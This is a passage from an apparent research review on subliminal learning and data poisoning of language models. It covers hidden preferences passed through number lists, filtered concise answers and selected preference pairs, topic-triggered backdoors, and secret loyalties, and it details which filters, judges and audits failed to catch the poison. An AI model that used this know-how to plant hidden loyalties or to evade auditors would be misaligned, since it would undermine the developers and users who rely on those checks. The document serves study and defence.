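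Schrodi and colleagues then left the entangled tokens out of the training data, and the student still acquired the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, raise a further problem: if training only made the word more likely, a student that prefers cats should sometimes call the cat its least favourite animal, and they report that it never does. But a commenter who replicated the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano found that the student named the owl as its least favourite 1.05% of the time, against less than 0.0005% for the original model, so some of the effect may simply be the word becoming more likely.

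Schrodi and colleagues argue that a teacher passes on its trait through divergence tokens, the few points in a list where a teacher told to love owls and one told to love cats would write different numbers. At most points, the two would write the same number. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main test, in which the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens from the training calculation. The shuffling result also fits this account, since shuffling separates each number from the context in which it revealed the teacher's preference.

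The small models don't fit this pattern as well. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. How often each number appears is evidently enough for transfer in some models, while others depend more on the order of the numbers.

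Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data but don't explain how learning them produces a fondness for owls. Blank and colleagues try to supply that part. As a model reads text, it represents what it has read as long lists of internal values, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that someone adds to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt about cats acts much like one. They measured it as the average difference the prompt makes to the activations $h$ over many number requests $x$:

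$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right].$$

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the vector was removed from the prompted teacher as it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to an unprompted model produced numbers that did pass on the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

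This account also explains why some animals do not transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up those whose vectors could steer the original model, and the four whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. The account also offers a reason for the same-model condition, because different models represent "cat" with different patterns of activation.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence against part of it. When they made a teacher with a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they made the teacher with a prompt, the student acquired the preference just as well, but its activations showed no such match. They also tried and failed to learn a vector directly from the prompted teacher's numbers. The findings may differ partly because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector taken from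 requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the prompt caused. The two teams also mostly used different models.

The result of Hadley and Gultepe's other experiment is harder to dismiss. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. If the teacher encoded the animal through sensible associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, noise should have weakened them. The links between animals and numbers seem to be largely accidental and specific to a model's parameters, so that a student can decode them only if it has the same links.

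These accounts are partly compatible. Divergence tokens could be the places where a steering vector changes which number is chosen, and some of them could also be entangled tokens. The steering account has the best experimental support as a description of what many students learn, but Blank and colleagues themselves do not claim that it explains the whole effect.

### A trait that depends on the system prompt

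Whether a student shows the trait can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. Under that prompt, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The students' rate was 12.9% with an empty system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. Little of the 19.9% is likely to be transfer from the wolf numbers, because students trained with an empty prompt scored 18.8% under the same ChatGPT prompt.

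The contrast was larger in the reverse case, where students trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves 95.7% of the time under that prompt and 0.7% of the time under Qwen's. The system prompt acted somewhat like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Nief and colleagues found that switching off the trained changes only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect. A tester who changed the system prompt could therefore miss a trait that the model still has under its usual one.

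Nief and colleagues went further and called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, showed that these results depended mostly on the training settings. When Feng tuned the size of the training adjustments for each case, even the smallest add-ons passed on the trait from 10,000 examples. Full fine-tuning needed far more data and approached the add-ons' results only as the dataset grew towards a million examples.

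Showing the student 25,800 different examples twice each worked better than showing it the same 10,000 examples 40 times, as one would expect if each new list adds a few more divergence tokens. A large, varied dataset is therefore more useful to an attacker than a small one that the victim trains on for longer.

### Subliminal learning as an attack

Developers have little reason to train a chatbot on random numbers, so an attacker would have to use code or worked solutions, which Cloud and colleagues showed can carry a trait. The attack would also work only if the victim used the right base model, a compatible system prompt and suitable training settings, none of which the attacker controls. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle", because changing any one of many variables can remove it. In the main experiments, every training example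 came from the biased teacher, whereas a developer may dilute a downloaded dataset by mixing it with several others.

The best evidence on how many number lists it takes to pass on a trait is weak. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained student models on between 100 and 8,000 lists from a sycophantic teacher, one that agrees with users' false statements. Sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 lists. However, they used GPT-2, a tiny, old model, and did not mix the lists with clean data. They also scored answers with software that measures how similar two sentences are, a crude way to tell agreement from disagreement. Souly and colleagues also reported a figure of 250, for documents, but the match is probably a coincidence.

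Other traits give weaker results. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports an attempt to pass on a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

An attacker can pass on traits more reliably by steering the teacher than by prompting it. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a steering vector to make the teacher favour a chosen answer, and used this instead of a prompt. Across four models, prompted teachers meaningfully passed on animal preferences in only one, while steered teachers did so in all four. Steered teachers could also make a student more likely to produce a whole false or harmful sentence, such as one saying that Barack Obama runs Apple. The probability of such sentences stayed low, so few users would see one.

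*Beyond Owls* (2026) moves from opinions to behavior. A teacher steered to cheat at chess wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on them cheated more often, while students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did not. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, as well as from the numbers it wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) notes that a teacher's full probabilities carry more information than its sampled text. An ordinary published dataset contains only the text, so the chess result is more relevant to distillation inside a company, where developers have access to the teacher, than to a dataset on Hugging Face.

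The number-sequence method is a weak way for a stranger to poison someone else's model. It can get past a content filter, but the attacker can't rely on the result or control it precisely. Hollinsworth's worry about accidents is more plausible. A company that fine-tunes a model on text from an earlier fine-tune of the same base already meets the hardest condition, and it may well use the same system prompt and training settings both times.

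## A concise-answer dataset that carries a hidden preference

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, revised October 2026), Draganov and colleagues replaced the number lists used in subliminal learning with short answers to ordinary questions, which developers do train on.

Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. They had to use as few words as possible, and a system prompt also told them to love a particular target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The resulting dataset looks like one for making chatbots brief, and it works as one. Training on it cut GPT-4.1's average answer from 273 characters to 33, about the same length as after training on a clean version written without the instruction to love a target.

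The team deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" for the UK, to remove open references to the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favour towards the target, and the team discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. Most of the remaining answers are bland. For example, the pro-UK teacher described an API as "A software intermediary." A few answers still contain traces of the preference. The same teacher gave tea and rain as two examples of a liquid, and the pro-Catholic teacher completed a rhyme on "fire" and "spire" with "choir".

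### Success by student and target

The team fine-tuned four student models on these datasets and asked each one, in 50 wordings, to name its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often they named the target.

| Teacher | Student | Catholicism | Reagan | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3 | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 44% | 16% |
| Gemma-3 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 76% | 46% | 65% |
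| Gemma-3 | Gemma-3 | 62% | 92% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | 42% | 74% | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 92% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 20% | 42% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3 | 10% | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OLMo-2 | 40% | 68% | 28% | 2% |

Students trained on the clean datasets never scored above 2%, while those trained on Gemma's poisoned datasets averaged 51% and those trained on GPT-4.1's averaged 37%, so the effect is real and often large. (The paper gives 51% as the average for all 32 runs, but its own figures average 44%.) Each rate is based on about 50 answers, so small differences between cells mean little. The team also used a looser count that accepts answers close to the target, such as Bush or Coolidge for Reagan. The looser count should never be lower than the strict one, but in one later Reagan run the looser count was 44% and the strict count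 was 60%, presumably because they used separate sets of answers.

GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. The team suggests that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse to play someone who loves Stalin, whatever its system prompt. After training on GPT-4.1's dataset, GPT-4.1 Mini instead named Stalin as its *least* favourite leader in 61% of answers, compared with 9% after clean training.

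Results varied widely across three more students, each trained on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%. For Catholicism the order reversed, with Qwen3 at 12% and Gemma-4 at 38%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism. Gemma-4 is the teacher's successor, so being in the teacher's model family evidently doesn't predict how well the attack works.

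The effect also depends on the target. The team made datasets for 30 public figures, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher, and trained Gemma-3 students of three sizes. In the largest student, mentions rose by ten percentage points or more for 11 of the 30. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points and Nelson Mandela 48, while Angela Merkel, George Orwell, Pablo Picasso and Al Capone gained nothing at any size. This test was harder than the one for presidents because a question about one's favourite person has thousands of possible answers. At least in the two smaller sizes, the figures who gained tended to be ones the students already favoured, so an attacker might not be able to promote an obscure company this way.

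Training on the poisoned answers also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, which could give the attack away. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma-3 fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. The losses were much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. Developers who downloaded the data would have no clean version to compare against and might blame the terse style, but many would drop the dataset anyway after a loss this large.

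### Why the preference crosses model families

The link between an owl and a number is an accident of one model's parameters, but every large model has been trained on a lot of text in which Britain and tea occur together. A teacher from one family can therefore use that association, and a student from another can pick it up. Draganov and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining that connect a target with subtle patterns of wording and framing, but they have not identified those patterns.

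Their experiment with different kinds of prompt supports the idea. They had a model score each Alpaca prompt by how many different answers would be acceptable, then trained Gemma-3 on pro-Catholic answers to 5,000 prompts at a time. The most open-ended prompts produced a success rate above 50%, while moderately open-ended prompts produced one below 20%. The teacher has plenty of room to express a preference when asked for a metaphor or a film to watch, but none when asked who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*.

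Another experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The team used a steering vector to make Gemma-3-4B write pro-Catholic answers and did not filter them. Many of the answers openly praised God's creation. If students simply absorbed associations, this dataset should have worked better than the filtered one. But even by the looser count, most students trained on the steered data scored below 20% and none scored above 26%, a result the team calls confusing.

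Blank and colleagues had more success with steering vectors, in a setting closer to the number experiments. A teacher model with a preference for tigers paraphrased Alpaca answers without changing their meaning, and a student built from the same Llama model acquired the preference. A single steering vector accounted for the transfer. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Blank and colleagues used one model as teacher and student and looked for the vector inside it, whereas Draganov and colleagues steered one model and trained others on its text. This mechanism may require the student to share the teacher's internal directions, in which case transfer between model families must work some other way.

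Paraphrasing leaves a teacher less freedom than answering from scratch, but it can still pass on a trait when the teacher and student share a model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that favoured one animal to paraphrase existing text, then filtered the paraphrases strictly for faithfulness. Students' preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the text explicitly contradicted that preference. A developer who uses a model to tidy up a trusted dataset could therefore poison it by accident.

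It is debatable whether Phantom Transfer counts as subliminal learning, since tea is related in meaning to Britain. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a post about the work, the team acknowledges that readers of an earlier version had noticed such references and suspected that they accounted for all of the poisoning. A commenter on the newer post proposed that all language models share certain entanglements because they learn the same languages. A team member agreed but found the answer unsatisfying, because it gave no way to spot a poisoned dataset without already knowing the target.

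### What each defence knew and achieved

The paper reports that the attack survived 11 data-level defences, but one of these is a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. The table shows the attack's success rate after the control and each of the five main defences were applied to Gemma's datasets, averaged over four students and four targets. With no defence, the average was 51%.

| Defence | What it knew about the attack | Success rate afterwards |
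|---|---|---:|
| Random removal | Nothing | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | Nothing; used ordinary Alpaca answers for comparison | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | Had a clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
| Model judge, basic | That there might be poison | 53.3% |
| Model judge, informed | Target, method and examples | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase | Needed no knowledge | 35.9% |

**Word frequency.** For each word, this defence calculates

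$$\frac{\text{the word's share of the suspect dataset}}{\text{its share of the reference dataset}}$$

and deletes every sample containing a word for which the ratio is unusually high. It removed between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned samples, often because they contained computer code. On a clean dataset it removed 3.6%, so it was doing little more than deleting at random. The informed version should have had a great advantage, since the only difference between its two datasets was the poison, but it did no better.

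In the basic version of the model-judge filter, GPT-5.1-mini read up to 1,000 samples, described any suspicious themes, and then checked every sample against its description. It removed at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples and 7.8% of the clean ones, including random passwords and a headline about an actor's death. In the informed version, the team told the judge the target and how they had made the dataset. The judge then flagged the tea and the choir, but it removed no more than 5.8% of any dataset, and the student models trained on the rest still showed the preference.

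These removal rates are low partly because the team counted every answer from the biased teacher as poison, including "Madrid" for the capital of Spain, which no filter could or should recognise as such. The success rate after filtering is the fairer measure, and it shows that the preference was not passed on mainly through the recognisable references.

The tools themselves were adequate. Both removed every sample of an older backdoor that depended on a rare word. Two reconstructed attacks hid multiple-choice answers in innocent-looking replies, and a stronger judge, when told the code, found all of those examples without flagging any clean ones.

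The paraphrasing defence used GPT-5.1-mini to reword every answer. It was the most effective of the main defences, cutting the average success rate by about a third compared with random removal, so the paper understates the effect by calling it marginal. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, the rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan but rose from 36% to 52% for the UK. Paraphrasing can remove telltale wording, as when the British "bin liners" became "trash bags", but it is supposed to keep the content, so a teacher's tendency to choose some examples over others can survive.

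Four further defences (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) turn each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for samples that stand apart. After these methods filtered its training data without any information about the target, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. They were unlikely to work here because they look for an unusual minority, and every sample in these datasets came from the biased teacher.

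The last defence, a trained classifier, had the most help because it used labelled samples of the attack, which nobody outside an experiment would have. The team trained a small Gemma model on samples from the clean dataset and all four poisoned ones, then kept only the answers it classed as clean. The model classified about 30% of samples correctly according to the main text, or 40% according to the appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Stalin to zero and roughly halved those of Catholicism, to 34%, but mentions of Reagan remained at 56% and those of the UK at 36%.

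### Recognising a poisoned dataset without cleaning it

A classifier that is right 40% of the time is no use for deciding which answers to delete, but it may still be excellent for deciding whether to use a dataset at all. Suppose, hypothetically, that it labels 15% of clean answers as pro-Catholic and 25% of truly pro-Catholic ones. The label on a single answer would be very weak evidence, but in 1,000 answers, a clean dataset would yield about 150 such labels and the poisoned one about 250. Chance would change either number by only about a dozen, so a developer could almost always tell the two apart and reject the poisoned one.

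*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a similar approach works with much simpler tools. It uses word2vec and Sentence-BERT, which also turn text into lists of numbers, to match Phantom Transfer datasets to their targets from a short list, and it can also discover the topic of the bias without such a list. It first compares the datasets with a clean baseline, then shows how to estimate the signal when the defender may not know which model wrote the data.

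This weakens the paper's boldest claim, that nobody can filter out the poison even when they know exactly how it got there. That claim may hold for cleaning a dataset sample by sample, but a developer who can recognise the whole dataset as biased doesn't need to clean it. It is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it or chooses a target less distinctive than Catholicism.

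Reading the data can also help, though less reliably. Given a description of the method and 1,000 samples from each of five early datasets, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the datasets favouring Stalin, the UK and New York City but missed those favouring Catholicism and Reagan. When the prompt mentioned only a suspicion of poisoning, the model recognised only the Stalin dataset of those first three.

### Dilution and the attacker's position

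The attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. For the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents. To explain the difference, a commenter on the team's post suggested that clean answers about religion or film pull a model away from a general preference for Catholicism, while clean text that never contains a rare trigger doesn't train the model to forget what the trigger does.

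The main datasets were entirely poisoned, which is realistic for someone who publishes a whole dataset, but many developers mix a downloaded dataset with others. According to the team's post, the attack had no effect when open-ended poisoned samples were mixed half and half with clean ones, but it worked again when poisoned answers to narrow questions replaced the clean half. The team concludes that even answers to factual questions carry some poison. The simpler reading, which the commenter's argument favours, is that these answers merely don't counteract the other poisoned samples as clean data does. Either way, mixing in plenty of data that the developer has good reason to trust looks like the best protection in the study, and the developer doesn't need to know the target to use it.

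The team also combined the answers of two teachers in equal parts, and GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 22% to 44% of its answers. Both teachers had a preference for the same target, so the experiment did not test whether mixing in data without that preference would weaken the effect. Datasets from unrelated publishers would seldom share a target.

An insider would find this attack easier than an outsider would, because an insider can set the share of poisoned data and knows which defences the company uses. In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested an early version of the attack, using preferences for the UK and for turkeys. They assumed that the attacker was either an employee with access to the training data or a misaligned model assigned to write it. *Insider Training* concluded that defences could identify anomalous samples, a more hopeful conclusion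 than its successor's.

Finally, the main experiments tested only which favourite the students named, in five words or fewer. They don't show whether a model that names Reagan as its favourite president would also slant a summary of tax policy or advise a user how to vote. The closest to a different outcome is an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to make claims about itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned samples, it claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers, against 16% after clean training, and claimed superior intelligence in 100%, against 10%. The questions were yes-or-no, so this experiment also measured what the model said rather than how it acted.

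### A topic as the trigger

Draganov and colleagues also built a version in which the preference depends on the subject of the conversation. Gemma-3 reworded the Alpaca prompts under instructions to love Reagan, then answered them under instructions to love Catholicism. The team filtered out references to both and mixed 25,000 of the resulting pairs with 25,000 clean ones. They hoped students would learn to favour Catholicism only when a prompt had some connection to Reagan.

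The method worked to a degree. All four students named Catholicism more often when a question about religion mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States also raised the rate, but by less. The trigger is therefore vaguer than the rare strings used in other backdoor experiments. This could help an attacker, because ordinary users will set it off without help, but it also makes testers more likely to find it by accident. Again, neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the behaviour. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much less well, so an attacker can't count on an arbitrary pair working.

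Half the data in this version were clean, and the same proportion had been enough to stop the model from learning the simple preference. The different result here fits the commenter's argument about dilution, because clean pairs without a hint of Reagan don't contradict what the model learns to do when the hint is present.

### Questioning the trained models

If the data look clean, a developer can still examine the model. The team tried three audits on both the students with the simple pro-Reagan preference and those with the triggered one. Petri, an automated tool, uses one model to question the student and another to score the conversation. Direct questioning means asking the student about, for example, its loyalties or its favourite thing. In a prefill audit, the tester writes the opening words of the student's answer, such as the start of a sentence about loyalty, and the student completes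 it.

Petri did not help detect the poisoning. On its ten-point scale of how much a model needs attention, the pro-Reagan students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the default settings, and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. The table shows how often GPT-5 concluded that something was wrong when it judged the results of the other two audits.

| Model | Direct questions, simple | Direct questions, triggered | Prefill, simple | Prefill, triggered |
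|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | – | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Direct questions exposed every student with the simple preference, but they also raised a false alarm in 30% of the control audits. They were much less useful for identifying the problem. GPT-5 correctly described it as a slanted sentiment in 0% to 60% of these audits, depending on the student, and mentioned Reagan in no more than 40%. With the triggered students, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The 80% result for the triggered Gemma-3 is an exception to the paper's conclusion that such backdoors evade audits, and it is the only row with a matching control. The other students are also compared with a Gemma-3 control, so their results can't separate the effect of the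 poison from ordinary differences between models.

None of the direct questions were about presidents. The team's own measurements show that the model would have answered "Reagan" most of the time if asked about them. A developer can prepare questions about many politicians, countries and companies in advance and compare the answers before and after training. This would expose a simple preference for anything on the list, but it would expose a triggered preference only if the questions happened to include the trigger.

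### Secret loyalties

Draganov and colleagues say the work was motivated by a larger concern about secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor without users, operators or auditors knowing. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. An accompanying post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, classifies these loyalties by how often they are active, from only after a specific password to in every conversation, and by how freely the model acts on them, from producing a fixed output to judging for itself what would best serve the principal.

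The post mentions a real case that resembles one. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said nobody had intended this.

A model that names Reagan as its favourite president is far from secretly loyal to him. Its preference is always active, but the model does nothing for Reagan beyond saying his name, and it will reveal the preference to anyone who asks. For this reason, *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, ranks systematic ideological bias as the least concerning form of subversion, below backdoors and well below a model that schemes for its principal. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that the hard part is using training data alone to make a model pursue a government's interests as a goal, since a capable model already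 knows who the government is and what it wants.

The research agenda cites Phantom Transfer to show that traits can pass through training data even after filtering. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), the most direct test of a loyalty so far, used openly harmful conversations rather than concealed ones to train models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Questioning the models mostly failed to reveal the loyalty, but a model that screened the data could pick out poisoned examples. The training took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor needed fewer than 1,000.

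An attacker would want to combine the hidden data of one experiment with the hidden behaviour of the other, but neither experiment shows that this is possible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) has begun to test the combination, using traits such as cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results.

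## Social bias hidden in stories, code and selected preference data

In subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer, a teacher model with the trait writes the training data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can instead select existing records, written by others for ordinary purposes, that together push a student model towards the trait. The method comes from a theory of how harmless-looking data can change a model. A Korean team later used the same theory to hide social stereotypes in stories and code, and to screen for them.

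### Log-linearity

Given a system prompt $s$ and a question $p$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $r$. Log-linearity is the hypothesis that the logarithm of this probability is roughly an inner product of two vectors, or lists of numbers. One vector depends only on the system prompt, the other only on the question and response:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

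The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so vectors that point in similar directions have a large positive inner product.

The formula could fit anything if the vectors were long enough, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if short vectors are enough. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that they are enough for a wide range of modern models. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, puts the useful length at about 10,000 entries, which is far smaller than the number of possible prompts and responses.

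Write $\phi(\varnothing)$ for the vector when there is no system prompt. A prompt telling the model to love owls then corresponds to a direction, $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, and its effect on any one response is

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx v_s \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

An answer that praises owls has a large positive value. A recipe or a list of numbers has a value near, but rarely exactly, zero, so almost every text leans slightly towards or away from the owl prompt.

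Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how training adds these small leanings together. Fine-tuning raises the total log-probability of the $n$ training examples, which is roughly $\phi(\varnothing) \cdot \sum_i \psi(p_i, r_i)$. If the $\psi$ vectors hardly change during training, the model improves mainly by moving $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of their sum. The push towards owls is then

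$$v_s \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(p_i, r_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_s \cdot \psi(p_i, r_i).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example favours owls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 examples, the total bias is about 5 with a standard deviation of 10, so it is lost in the noise. Over 25,000 examples, the total is about 1,250 with a standard deviation of about 158. Someone who reads 100 of the examples is therefore unlikely to notice the effect that all 25,000 will have on the model.

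The theory also explains the original owl experiment. A model's outputs are on average at least as likely under the prompt that produced them as under any other, so the average of $\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p)$ over the owl-loving teacher's number lists can't be negative. The lists are therefore biased towards owls, though each only very slightly.

To explain why data chosen with one model affect another, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models have roughly the same $\psi$ vectors. This assumption is harder to accept, because if it held for all text, number lists should also pass on traits between model families, and mostly they don't. Perhaps the vectors are more similar across models for ordinary sentences than for strings of numbers.

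### Choosing data instead of writing them

A preference dataset contains questions, each with a chosen answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. Logit-Linear Selection, the method that Aden-Ali and colleagues derived from the theory, gives every pair a score:

$$w = \left[\log P(r^+ \mid s, p) - \log P(r^- \mid s, p)\right] - \left[\log P(r^+ \mid p) - \log P(r^- \mid p)\right].$$

The first bracket measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer with the trait prompt, and the second measures the same thing without it. The attacker keeps only the highest-scoring pairs.

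Take the rosemary seller again. The seller downloads a public preference dataset and scores it with a prompt about loving rosemary. One question asks how to keep bread fresh. The chosen answer recommends a linen cloth and the rejected one a plastic bag. These log-probabilities are invented:

| | Linen cloth (chosen) | Plastic bag (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No system prompt | −42.0 | −40.5 | −1.5 |
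| Rosemary prompt | −41.2 | −40.9 | −0.3 |

The score is $-0.3 - (-1.5) = 1.2$. The model still gives the plastic bag a higher probability, but the rosemary prompt has multiplied the odds of the linen cloth over the plastic bag by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. In practice the seller would divide the score by the combined length of the answers, so that long answers don't dominate. For answers totalling 30 tokens, the result would be 0.04. The seller only needs to keep thousands of pairs like this one, and doesn't need to know why liking rosemary goes with linen cloths.

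The seller has only removed pairs, without writing any or changing any labels. Every remaining pair is genuine, so a developer who checks one will find an ordinary answer about bread that traces back to a reputable source. The seller could publish the result as a smaller, cleaned-up edition of a well-known dataset, and a developer would have to compare it with the full dataset to notice the odd selection.

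Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference pairs because the differences between chosen and rejected answers are more varied than the answers in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. Those answers tend to lean in similar directions, which leaves less to select from.

To test the method, they had a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model score Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data for training helpful assistants. They kept the top-scoring tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. They then trained students by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Shetty describes three sets of students. The first was meant to bring up a particular animal that its training data never mentioned. The second was meant to answer in a foreign language after training only on English, and the third to behave like a despotic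 ruler. The students showed the planted behaviour without any system prompt. For example, when asked about budgeting, one student compared unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.

The team also proved that if the scoring model and the student start out nearly identical and log-linearity holds, training on the selected pairs changes the student's preferences between answers in a way that correlates with the change the trait prompt would have caused. Like the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, this result gives more information about the direction of the change than about its size. It doesn't cover a student from another model family, so evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

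### Replications, and a dataset where selection failed

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the method with a much smaller scoring model, an OLMo-2 with one billion parameters. From 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs they selected 25,000 to make models sycophantic and another 25,000 to make them misaligned. They trained five students on each selection, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model. Both traits became more common than in the original models and than in students trained on 25,000 random pairs. This is good evidence that the selection, rather than the preference training itself, caused the change. (SALVE, their method for describing what a dataset teaches, could often recover the trait from the selected pairs.)

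However, they cut every answer to its first 20 tokens. A developer would probably notice that the answers break off mid-sentence, and the result doesn't show how well the attack works with complete answers.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also got the method to work on Tulu 2.5, but it nearly failed on preference data used for Olmo 3. They trained 24 students with various settings, and the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made students less than three percentage points more sycophantic than random pairs did. With Olmo 3's own training settings, there was no difference.

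The reason seems to be that the whole dataset already leaned towards sycophancy. In the part they selected from, a large Qwen3 model had written every chosen answer and a tiny one every rejected answer. The developers wanted the student to learn from the difference in quality, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Preference training on the full dataset raised this behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 12% to 32% of test conversations. The rate was 35% after training on the two-model part alone, and 0.6% when the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

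The text of the dataset gave almost no warning that it would cause sycophancy. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the dataset, contained a factual correction by a user, and none showed the model giving in. A judge model found agreement with the user's position slightly more often in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones. Removing the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs didn't help, because more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without reducing the sycophancy.

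Nobody attacked Olmo 3, but this result suggests that someone who publishes preference data can plant a trait just by choosing which model writes the good answers and which writes the bad ones. The result also limits how useful Logit-Linear Selection is as an attack, because selecting pairs adds little when almost every pair in the dataset carries the same signal.

### A judge with a favourite animal

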